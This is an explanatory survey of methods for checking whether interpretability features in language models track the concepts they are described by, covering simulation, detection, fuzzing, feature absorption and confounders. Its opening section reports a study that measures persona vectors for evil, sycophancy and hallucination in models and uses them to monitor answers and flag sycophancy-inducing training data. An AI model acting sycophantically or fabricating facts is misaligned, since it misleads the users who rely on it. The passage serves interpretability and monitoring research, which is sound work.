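Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies the contrast method to a model's own character traits, mainly evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). It uses two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automated procedure generates prompts that make a model display a trait or its opposite. The trait's vector is the difference between the model's internal states in the two kinds of answers.

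To test the vectors on elicited answers, the researchers wrote system prompts (instructions that apply to a whole conversation) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and paired them with various questions. They measured the vector's activation before the model answered and compared it with how strongly the answer showed the trait. The activation tended to be higher before evil, sycophantic or hallucinated answers. Anthropic's summary of the study shows this in a scatter plot but gives no correlation coefficient.

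In this test, the activation comes from the prompt, and the trait score is for the answer that the model then writes. This makes the result useful for monitoring, since the activation could warn of a bad answer in advance. But the same pattern could appear if the vector were only active on descriptions of evil, because a system prompt that tells the model to be evil both describes evil and makes evil answers more likely. A stricter test would compare different answers under the same system prompt.

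The study also used natural conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers used the vector to estimate how much training on each conversation would increase a trait. They then trained models on the conversations with the highest estimates, on those with the lowest and on a random selection. Compared with training on the random selection, training on the highest group made the trait stronger, and training on the lowest group usually made it weaker.

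The result on natural data is therefore about how the conversations change a model in training, not about how activations correlate with ratings of the conversations. It also suggests that such a correlation could be misleading. The pattern remained when the researchers first used a language model to remove conversations that openly displayed the trait. Some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector even though a language model judge hadn't flagged them. A comparison with ratings would count these as false positives. But if training on them does make a model more sycophantic, the vector's activation reflects a real connection that the raters missed, and "sycophancy" is too narrow a description of what the vector measures.

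### Mentioning, depicting and expressing a concept

A passage can be about fear, show a frightened person or come from a frightened writer. If raters only score how strongly the text expresses fear, each has to decide which of these counts. Asking a separate question about each avoids the problem, as in this invented example with a scale from 0 to 3.

| Passage | Does it discuss fear? | Does it show someone else who is afraid? | Does the writer sound afraid? |
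|---|---|---|---|
| Fear raises the heart rate. | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| He held his breath as footsteps approached. | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Please hurry, I can hear him on the stairs! | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The researcher can then correlate the activations with the answers to each question separately. The three answers often agree in ordinary text, since frightened people tend to talk about fear, so the sample has to include enough passages on which the answers differ. Otherwise, all three correlations will be similar.

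Existing rubrics often mix questions about whether a text has a property with questions about whether it mentions something. For CivilComments, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* asked the judge whether a comment was itself offensive, but only whether it mentioned religion. Both questions are reasonable, but a polite complaint about offensive language would score 0 on the first, while a polite complaint about religion would score 1 on the second.

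One of the retrieval queries in the same paper was for text from a model stuck in a repetitive loop. A standard search method, which compares the overall meaning of texts, returned a document about such loops. A search using SAE features returned a document that contained one, repeating the French words "de la peur et de la peur et". A rater asked whether the text was about repetition would have marked the better result as wrong.

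How Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors suggests what to ask when rating passages for emotion. They used stories written under instructions that banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the vectors come from text that shows an emotion without naming it. The stories also mixed first-person and third-person narration, so there is little reason to expect the vectors to distinguish a frightened narrator from a frightened character.

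The layer also affects what an emotion vector responds to. In the early layers, the vector was active on the emotion word whether a user wrote about feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, its activation was still strong when the user wrote about feeling the emotion but close to zero when the statement was negated. Ratings of whether a passage mentions the emotion would probably agree better with activations in the early layers, and ratings of whether someone feels it with activations in the late layers.

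In conversations, the rater also needs to know whose emotion to judge. Sofroniew and colleagues built separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion, and found that the two kinds pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their original vectors, built from stories, were more similar to those for the current speaker. In one transcript, the "calm" vector was essentially inactive during a user's excited message and active during the assistant's measured reply. Averaging over the whole conversation would blur this difference, so it is better to rate and average each speaker's turns separately.

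These three questions still miss some cases. In one template, a user reports feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, activation of the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, including on the user's words. The user is cheerful and doesn't mention fear, so all three ratings would be 0 for both doses. The higher dose would get a higher rating on a fourth question about whether the situation would alarm an informed reader.

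## Asking the rater to predict activations instead

So far, raters have judged how strongly a text expresses a concept. Researchers can instead give a person or model the same description and ask them to predict how strongly the feature will activate on the text. The answer is a prediction about the model under study rather than a judgment about the text alone, and researchers can check it against the recorded activations.

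A concept rating and a predicted activation often match, but they can differ. A passage about a draughts club might deserve a 3 out of 10 for chess, while the best prediction for a rarely active chess feature is zero. A long essay on chess expresses the concept more strongly than a news item that contains the word "checkmate" once, yet the maximum activation could be the same on both.

Some feature descriptions don't name anything a rater could look for in the text. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI describes a feature in a small model that is active on assorted function words and punctuation and makes words like "she" and "her" more likely to come next. It is best described as promoting gendered pronouns, which isn't something a passage can express. A rater could try to predict the activations instead, but would have to guess when that particular model is about to write a pronoun.

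The choice also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. To test whether a feature tracks fear, they need ratings for fear. If they only want an accurate description of the feature, they can keep rewriting it until the predictions improve. They might end up with "the word 'afraid' in polite refusals", which predicts the activations well and shows that the feature doesn't track fear.

### Simulation

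*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced *simulation*, the best-known prediction test, and applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older open model.

1. Describe. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activations, and writes a short description.
2. Predict. GPT-4 receives only the description and some passages, and predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token.
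3. Correlate. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations.

For a neuron described as "chess", the second step might give these invented numbers:

| Token | He | moved | his | bishop | and | won | the | game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Real | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The correlation is 0.96 even though the predictions are too high, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. It depends mostly on whether the large values are on the right tokens.

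Most neurons scored poorly: Feldhus and Kopf report that only 1,000 of the 307,200 scored at least 0.8. Another study of the same descriptions puts the number at about 1,700, which is still under 1%. Feldhus and Kopf also point out that a high score may come from the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns rather than from a good description.

Five months later, Bricken and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features. Claude wrote each description after reading 49 examples from different parts of the feature's activation range. It then predicted the activations of all 540 tokens in the 60 test examples, and the researchers scored the predictions with Spearman correlation. Claude predicted the features' activations considerably better than those of the model's neurons. That comparison is more informative than either set of scores alone, because any weakness in Claude's predictions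 should affect features and neurons alike.

Simulation is still in use. In their November 2025 survey, Feldhus and Kopf call it the most widespread automated approach and list eleven studies under it. But it takes a lot of compute for SAEs with hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers often test those with yes-or-no questions, which take less.

### Good simulation scores for poor descriptions

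*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of the OpenAI descriptions that had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and wrote a sentence around each. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the description. The researchers checked the results by hand and removed ambiguous sentences.

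On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the text that matched their descriptions, and 50% of the text that activated them matched the descriptions. The mean F1 was 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday", inactive on "Thursday" and active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The descriptions did contain information about their neurons, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero.

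The high simulation scores are a result of top-and-random sampling with only ten passages, five of each kind. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The description can only lose points if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share $n$ of the corpus does, the probability of this is

$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

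If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test misses the mistake 99.5% of the time, even though the neuron does not activate on half of what the description covers.

Bricken and colleagues' test included the top tokens in other contexts, so it would catch some overly broad descriptions. It would probably miss this one, because "2001" isn't one of the neuron's top tokens.

The specificity of 50% needs a different explanation. The five passages that activate the neuron most strongly can't show which unrelated text activates it more weakly, and weak activations have little effect on a Pearson correlation anyway. Huang and colleagues counted all activations above zero equally. Somebody who cares mainly about strong activations could reasonably consider their test too harsh, but that objection doesn't apply to "Thursday", which didn't activate the neuron at all.

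They also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score. This is weak evidence because the simulation scores covered a narrow range, with all 300 between 0.8 and 1.

### Detection and fuzzing

In EleutherAI's two tests, the rater uses the description to classify text as active or inactive. In detection, the rater predicts which plain passages activate the feature anywhere, and in fuzzing, whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it.

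The 2024 blog post gives the original design. For detection, the researchers took five activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range and 20 random inactive ones, and showed the model five passages at a time. For fuzzing, they took seven activating passages from each tenth and highlighted the correct tokens in five of the seven and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two.

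Differences between a description's fuzzing and detection scores can be useful. Suppose a feature is active on "the" in machine-learning papers. The description "the word 'the'" should do very well on fuzzing, because it identifies the right token in every passage. It should do little better than guessing on detection, since most random English passages also contain "the". The description "machine-learning papers" should do well on detection but poorly on fuzzing, because it doesn't identify the token.

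*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of scores for individual features. Guessing would score about 0.5. A feature for feminine pronouns and nouns indicating a female presence scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, with a vague description that covered names and common nouns for people, places and ideas, scored 0.68 and 0.56.

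They also had people judge how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 passages in total, on a four-point scale similar to the 0-to-3 rubric for Claude 3 Sonnet. They then computed the Spearman correlation between these human scores and the scores from each automated test.

| Test | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
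| Embedding | 0.32 |

*Surprisal* measures whether a language model predicts text that activates the feature better after reading the description. *Embedding* uses a small model to compare the overall meaning of the description with that of each passage.

On this evidence, the two cheaper tests are about as good as simulation, and fuzzing may be better. However, the top score on the human scale was for descriptions that explained why the feature activated on particular tokens, which is close to what fuzzing measures.

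There is also reason to be cautious about fuzzing, because the scoring model failed on the wrongly highlighted passages in EleutherAI's earlier experiments. The researchers found this concerning because they had picked the wrong tokens at random, which should have made the mistakes easy to spot.

### The intruder task

A clear feature with a bad description gets a low score on both of these tests. Paulo and Belrose's intruder task avoids this problem because it needs no description. The rater looks for the one inactive passage among five. The idea comes from a 2009 test of topic models, in which people looked for the word that didn't belong in a list.

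The four activating passages all come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. People averaged 64%, and 78% when the activations came from the highest tenths. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%.

Besides the correlation of 0.83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the paper reports a correlation of 0.75 between human and model scores on this task, from a comparison of several tests on 105 features. In the same comparison, fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human intruder scores. So leaving out the description did not clearly improve agreement with people, at least for features whose descriptions were good enough for fuzzing to work.

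The task can't test whether a feature stands for a particular concept. A feature for horror-film titles and a feature for fear could both get perfect scores, and you couldn't tell from the scores which was which. The task works best for finding features that have some consistent pattern before anyone tries to describe them.

### What the tests cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with 100 passages each, at 2024 prices.

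| Test | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Predicting all the tokens at once requires the model's probabilities for the tokens in the prompt, which providers of leading closed models don't release. The $31,500 is therefore hypothetical. Embedding is the cheapest test, at about $50.

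The real difference in cost may be larger than the difference within each column. Detection and fuzzing scores were distributed similarly with either model, but simulation scores were higher with Claude than with Llama. The researchers therefore suggest comparing detection on Llama with simulation on Claude, which costs about 370 times as much if Claude has to work token by token.

A concept rating should cost about as much as a detection answer, because in both cases a model reads a short passage and a description and writes very little. But the test requires many more passages, so rating 10,000 random passages for each of 100,000 features would cost 100 times as much as detection, or about $59,000 with Llama.

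This hardly matters for a claim about a single concept. At the same price, 10,000 ratings for fear would cost about 60 cents, and the researcher could compare them with every feature in every model that might represent fear. Fuzzing answers can't be reused this way because the highlights are specific to one feature.

### Changing the description

van der Ben and colleagues compared simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth test called *purity*, in which a model rates natural passages from 0 to 2 for how well they fit the description. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, with the activations predicting the concept. Purity is therefore a form of concept rating, which makes this 2026 study the most direct comparison between ratings and predictions.

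The table shows how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features when the researchers changed one thing at a time. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B. A value near 1 means the change hardly affected the scores.

| Test | Reworded description | Description by another model | New draw of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.57 / 0.44 | −0.02 / −0.05 |
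| Detection | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Purity | 0.65 / 0.85 | 0.48 / 0.29 | −0.01 / −0.08 |

Rewording a description should preserve its meaning, so a good test should have a high value in the first column, and every test except fuzzing does. A different model may write a description with a different meaning, so some change in the second column is legitimate. Concept ratings were more sensitive than detection to both kinds of change to the description, and they were no steadier than simulation when the examples changed.

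The researchers conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every change they tried, which is hard to reconcile with its good agreement with people in the two EleutherAI studies. One possible explanation is that fuzzing scores differed little between features here, which would make the reliability values low even if each score moved only slightly. The studies also used different models and prompts. Until someone compares the tests with human judgements and repeats them under these changes in the same experiment, it seems sensible to report detection alongside fuzzing.

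All of these results come from one scoring model, Gemini Flash. The study measured only whether scores were consistent, so a test that gave the same wrong answer every time could still do well in the table.

### Activation strength and missed cases

Simulation asks for the strength of each activation, while detection and fuzzing ask only whether the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues defend this by arguing that a yes-or-no prediction could capture most of the variance of an SAE feature, because the feature is nearly always silent. For a rare feature whose non-zero activations have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a perfect yes-or-no prediction captures a share of about

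$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

This is 75% if the activations are spread evenly between zero and the maximum. But if 900 activations have a strength of 1 and 100 have a strength of 10, it is only 33%. So the argument is weakest for features like the Golden Gate Bridge one, which seem to have many weak activations and a few very strong ones.

Researchers can recover some information about strength by reporting accuracy separately for each part of the activation range. Paulo and Belrose tested this more directly with a version of the intruder task in which all five passages activated the feature. Four came from one tenth of its range and the intruder from another. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when it was a very weak activation among very strong ones. When it was a strong activation among weak ones, the model did worse than guessing, at about 13%.

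If a feature measured the degree of some property, the two versions should be about equally hard. The difference probably arises because the strongest passages share an obvious theme while the weak ones are more varied, so the rater sees a strong passage as the best example of the theme and wrongly picks a weak one as the odd one out. Concept ratings on a fine scale suit questions about degree better, because the researcher can check directly whether higher ratings go with stronger activations.

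None of the prediction tests is good at finding text that expresses the concept without activating the feature. Detection includes passages where the feature is silent, and a description loses points if it fits one of them, but random samples rarely contain such a passage. If a concept is present in 0.1% of passages and the feature misses half of them, a detection test with 100 random silent passages has about a 5% chance of including a missed case. Rating 10,000 random passages for the concept would find about five. EleutherAI acknowledges that random passages provide only weak evidence about whether a description is too broad. Huang and colleagues found so many missed cases because they started with text that fitted the description and then checked the activations.

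## Text that expresses the concept but leaves the feature silent

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tried to establish five things about each feature they studied in detail, including high sensitivity. The next year, Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet and listed only two aims for their four example features, specificity and an influence on behaviour. Their raters saw only text that activated the features, so they did not rate any passages that the features missed.

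### High specificity with low sensitivity

Suppose a feature described as "fear" gives these counts on a corpus of a million passages:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Feature silent | 760 | 999,040 | 999,800 |
| Total | 950 | 999,050 | 1,000,000 |

The specificity is 190 of 200, or 95%, and the sensitivity is 190 of 950, or 20%. A researcher who rates all 200 active passages learns only the top row, which would be the same whether the feature missed no passages about fear (a sensitivity of 100%) or missed 18,810 of them (1%).

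Only 0.076% of the silent passages express fear, so the researcher would have to rate about 1,300 of them to find one missed passage. Estimating the sensitivity to within 8 percentage points takes about 100 passages that express the concept, and collecting that many by random sampling takes about 105,000 ratings.

Rating errors can also badly distort the estimate. If a rater mislabels 1% of the fearful passages and 1% of the others, the measured sensitivity falls from 20% to 1.7%, because the feature is silent on nearly all of the passages wrongly marked as fearful. A second, more careful rater could remove most of these errors with little extra work by checking only the passages the first one marked as fearful.

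Searching for words like "afraid" and "scared" finds relevant text much faster, but it misses text that expresses fear without those words. If the feature mostly responds to the words themselves, its sensitivity will look far higher than it is.

### Several features for one concept

Sometimes a feature is silent on text that expresses its concept because another feature covers that text. The main Arabic feature does not activate on the prefix "al-", which a second feature covers. Bricken and colleagues also found a third feature that covers the first token of characters that span two tokens. These gaps lower the main feature's correlation with Arabic script, but they would matter less for ratings of whole passages, since a passage containing "al-" almost always contains other Arabic text that activates the main feature.

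SAEs with more features divide concepts more finely, which researchers call *feature splitting*. With 512 features, the SAE had a single base64 feature, which seemed to be active on all base64 text. With 4,096 features, it had three. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to strings that decode to ordinary text. Together they seemed to cover the same text as the single feature, but each alone has a lower sensitivity to "base64". With 16,384 features, the SAE had many more base64 features.

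A researcher can deal with splitting by treating the whole group of features as one detector that is active whenever any member is. The group is at least as sensitive as any single member, but it also has the false positives of all its members.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested for feature splitting by training a classifier on the single SAE feature that best identified a concept, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split. In one SAE, the concept "starts with L" had split into one feature for the capital letter and another for the lower-case letter.

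### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found gaps that are much harder to spot. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, using the Gemma Scope SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for it. One feature looked like a good detector of tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't activate on the token "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead.

They call this *feature absorption*, and it follows from how SAEs learn. Training penalises activity, and every occurrence of "short" starts with S. Let $\mathbf{d}_S$ and $\mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the two concepts. An SAE can represent their sum with two features or with one:

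$$1\cdot\mathbf{d}_S + 1\cdot\mathbf{d}_{\text{short}} \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{d}_S+\mathbf{d}_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the penalty is the sum of the activations, it is 2 for the left side and about 1.41 for the right side. Both reconstruct the internal state perfectly, so training favours the right side, which uses a single feature. The "short" feature then carries the information about the first letter, and the "starts with S" feature can stay inactive.

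The researchers reproduced this with artificial data containing a broad concept in 25% of inputs and three others in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean feature for each. When one of the 5% concepts occurred only together with the broad one, the broad concept's feature failed to activate on exactly the inputs containing both. Those inputs made up a fifth of the broad concept's occurrences, so its feature had 80% sensitivity and perfect specificity.

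The "short" example was checked by removing features while the model named the word's first letter. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After the part of that feature pointing in the "starts with S" direction was taken out, removing the rest no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and more often in wider SAEs and those with fewer active features per token. The reported count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main features do not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

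Combining features helps less with absorption than with splitting, because someone looking for features about first letters wouldn't think to include one described as "the word 'short'", and there may be hundreds like it. Chanin and colleagues tested only spelling, where the correct labels are certain, so it isn't known how much absorption contributes to missed cases of a concept like fear.

### A description that is broader than the feature

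Low sensitivity can also result from an overly broad description. The chess feature described as "sports and games" has a sensitivity of 10%, even though it activates on all text about chess. A narrower description would raise the score without any change to the feature.

Automatic descriptions seem to be too broad fairly often. In early experiments, Tian and colleagues asked a model to write text that would activate a feature, and the text was less likely to do so when the prompt included an automatic description. After reading samples, they attributed this to descriptions that were too general and imprecise.

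Reading the missed passages can help a researcher tell the causes apart. If they are all about football and tennis, the description is too broad. If another feature with nearly the same description is active on most of them, the concept has probably split. Absorption is the most likely cause if the passages have little in common beyond the concept and each activates its own, more specific feature.

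### Testing features on newly written text

Tian and colleagues avoid the problem of bad descriptions by measuring a feature's sensitivity without a description. For each feature, they searched 2 million tokens of text and took 15 short excerpts that activated it. They gave the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new texts that kept the excerpts' common traits and varied in the same ways. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

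They first tested 2,061 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, and most did well. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 were active on no more than half of their new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. So a feature can have a clear theme and still miss most similar text, though this was uncommon among the features tested.

Average sensitivity fell as the SAEs got wider, from 0.92–0.94 for those with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often the features were active, and it also appeared in seven types of smaller SAEs.

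In a blinded human check, annotators rated the failed texts nearly as highly as real examples, and rated only one of the 62 "unrelated". This suggests that the model didn't just write bad imitations, but the check was small and at least one of the annotators was an author.

The averages exclude any feature with fewer than 15 examples in the 2 million tokens, and any that often stopped activating when the researchers cut its examples down to about 20 tokens. These filters removed 51% of the features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. The researchers acknowledge that the filtering favours common features and perhaps simple ones that don't depend on a long context. In the smaller SAEs, the filter for shortened examples raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98, so the averages are better for comparing SAEs than for estimating how much a typical feature misses. The method also ignores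 activation strength.

A high score on this test doesn't rule out the 20% in the table above either. For example, a feature described as "harmful requests" might be active only on requests about explosives. Its examples would all be about explosives, so the new texts would be too, and the feature could score 100% while missing every request about poison. The test measures sensitivity to whatever the examples have in common, which may be much narrower than the concept in the description.

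### Is generated text a fair test?

Generated texts may also be less varied than natural ones. Tian and colleagues compared the wording just before the activating tokens and found that two generated texts for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens 27.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for two natural examples. If the model mostly writes typical cases, the measured sensitivity will be too high, because the feature is rarely tested on unusual ones.

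Other problems lower the score. About 30% of the generated texts reached the word meant to activate the feature within five tokens, and features more often failed to activate on these texts. This may explain three of the eight features that scored zero despite being highly interpretable. The human check can't resolve this because it tested whether the failed texts resembled the examples, not whether the generated texts as a whole covered the ways people write about the concept. Testing that would require rating natural passages for some of the same features and comparing the two estimates.

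Paraphrases of natural text stay closer to real writing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature active on a text remained active on a paraphrase. They used TopK SAEs, which allow only the $k$ highest-scoring features to be active at once, so a feature can become inactive because other features outscored it, even if its own score barely changed.

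In SAEs trained on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of $k$, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128. Width made almost no difference. Features just above the cut-off dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity is lower in wider SAEs and higher in SAEs with more active features. However, the two studies tested very different features. In the paraphrase study, "rare" features are those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, and its averages exclude features below that range. In the SAE with a million features, about 107 are active per token, so the average feature is active on only about 0.01% of tokens. The paraphrase study's SAEs were also far smaller, with at most 12,288 features. Neither result necessarily holds for the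 other kind of SAE.

A paraphrase can also remove what a feature responds to. A feature for the word "afraid" should stop activating when "afraid" is replaced with "frightened", and Huang, Jiang and colleagues accept that some of the losses they count may have this cause.

### Labelled text and probes

If labelled text already exists, the researcher can measure sensitivity directly and can also train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. A linear probe estimates the probability that the concept is present as

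$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

Like a probe, an SAE feature starts from a weighted sum $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$, but the probe's weights come from fitting the labels. If a probe detects the concept in passages where the feature is silent, the internal state contained usable information that the feature missed. If the probe fails too, the labels may be wrong, or the layer may not represent the concept in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

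Chanin and colleagues compared probes for a token's first letter with the most similar SAE feature for each letter. No SAE matched the probes' F1 score. SAEs with fewer active features per token tended to have higher specificity and lower sensitivity.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the comparison for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. They took the concepts from published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to detect it. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that included it. The negatives were ordinary answers, plus some harder texts that used a related word in a different sense. Each trained method learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, and the test used about 72 others.

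| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Contrast direction | 0.942 |
| Probe | 0.940 |
| Ratings from 0 to 2 by a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the features with the matching descriptions did badly. But using the labels to choose a different feature from the same SAE closed about nine tenths of the gap to the probe. Most of the failure therefore seems to come from descriptions that pointed to the wrong feature. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that the poor result partly reflects shallow automatic descriptions.

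The word counter scores 0.914, nearly tying with the best SAE feature without using the model's internals, which is a reason for caution about all of these numbers. It probably does so well because generated texts about a concept repeat the same words. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether a method would find a concept when the usual words are absent. It's also unclear how the researchers combined the token scores, since the paper mentions the maximum in one place and the mean in another. The choice could matter a lot for a feature active on only one or two tokens.

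AUC on such balanced data also gives little information about how well a method detects rare concepts. Wu and colleagues therefore added 3,600 negatives, which left about 1% of the texts positive, and computed F1. The methods ranked mostly the same, and the SAE features chosen by description still did poorly.

Even an imperfect probe is useful for finding passages that a feature misses. Probes need labels for a concept someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE can find concepts nobody was looking for, and a probe can learn to detect something that merely tends to accompany the concept. In the fear example, suppose a probe flags 2,000 of the silent passages, including 700 of the 760 that express fear. Rating 100 of the flagged passages would find about 35 missed cases, while 100 random silent passages would most likely contain none. The probe would not flag the other 60 passages that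 express fear, so the researcher should still rate some unflagged passages or treat the resulting sensitivity as an upper limit.

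## Concepts that occur together and other false matches

In natural text, concepts tend to occur with particular topics, genres and phrases. Passages that express grief often mention funerals, come from obituaries or memoirs, and contain phrases such as "sorry for your loss". They may also be longer than average. A feature that responds to any of these will tend to be more active on passages with high grief ratings, even if it doesn't track grief. Statisticians call such a third variable a *confounder*.

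### Grief or funerals?

Suppose a feature tracks funeral settings, and its activations have a correlation of 0.8 with ratings for funerals. In the corpus, ratings for grief and funerals correlate at 0.6. If the feature has no other connection to grief, its correlation with grief ratings is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. A researcher who collected only grief ratings could easily conclude that the feature tracks grief and that careless raters weakened the correlation.

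The *partial correlation* measures how far two variables agree once a third has explained what it can. If $a$ is the activation, $g$ the grief rating and $f$ the funeral rating, it is

$$r_{ag\cdot f} = \frac{r_{ag} - r_{af}\,r_{gf}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{af}^2)(1-r_{gf}^2)}}$$

For the funeral feature, the numerator is $0.48 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. The table compares it with a feature that actually tracks grief.

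| | Funeral feature | Grief feature |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with grief | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Correlation with funerals | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Partial correlation with grief, given funerals | 0 | 0.73 |
| Partial correlation with funerals, given grief | 0.73 | 0 |

To use the formula, the researcher has to think of funerals as a possible confounder and get funeral ratings for the same passages. The formula also assumes that the relationships are roughly linear. With several confounders, the researcher uses linear regression to predict both the activations and the grief ratings from all of them, then correlates the two sets of residuals.

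The confounder's ratings have to be reliable too. If the funeral ratings have a reliability of 0.7, the funeral feature's partial correlation with grief is about 0.22 instead of zero, because controlling for noisy ratings removes only part of the influence of funerals.

The corpus also has to contain enough passages where only one of the two concepts is present. If grief and funerals correlated at 0.95, the real grief feature's partial correlation would drop from 0.73 to 0.38, and small rating errors could account for much of the remaining correlation. Reading these passages is a useful check, since a grief feature should be active on a letter about a dead dog but not on a price list for coffins.

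In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features from SAEs trained on an image model to objects that people had labelled in photographs. The feature that best matched "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its strongest examples, and at least one of them showed no ball. Photographs with a ball in them often show tennis, so it is hard to tell from matching alone whether the feature responds to the ball or to the tennis scene.

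Genre can produce an almost perfect false match. Dugan and colleagues studied features in models that detect AI-written text, including AI-written peer reviews of research papers. One feature, described as "double colons following bolded markdown section headers", was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. The description "written by an AI" would have had a specificity of 99.98% on these reviews. It would still be wrong, and a test on AI-written emails without section headers would probably show this.

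### The same feature on another corpus

The funeral feature's correlation with grief depends on how often the two concepts occur together, which varies between corpora. On a relationship-advice forum, where most grief is about break-ups, grief and funerals might correlate at only 0.1. The feature's correlation with grief would then be 0.08 if it still tracked funerals as well as before. A large change in correlation between corpora is therefore a warning sign, and testing on a second corpus can reveal a confounder that nobody thought to rate.

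*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes an extreme form of this problem. The researchers looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Within one dataset, a neuron's top sentences often shared a clear theme, but its top sentences in another dataset could share a different and equally clear theme. Directions that combined several neurons had the same problem. The researchers attributed this to the geometry of BERT's internal states and to each dataset covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They recommended testing any hypothesis about a neuron on several datasets.

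BERT is an old model, and its neurons are poor candidates for single concepts, but narrow datasets affect SAE features too. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the corpus, a model will probably describe the feature as "the word 'Tom'". That description will get a perfect score on held-out text from the same corpus, because "Tom" always follows "Hello" there too.

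As an informal check, the researchers also had language models turn some of the descriptions into regular expressions (search patterns that a program can apply exactly), then compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of the descriptions had an F1 of at least 99.5%. The rest were too broad to varying degrees, even though the automated scoring was meant to catch this.

In a larger example from the same paper, SAEs trained on a fine-tuned detector had many more features that strongly predicted AI authorship than SAEs trained on the original model did. This advantage disappeared on text from other sources.

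### Features with several unrelated meanings

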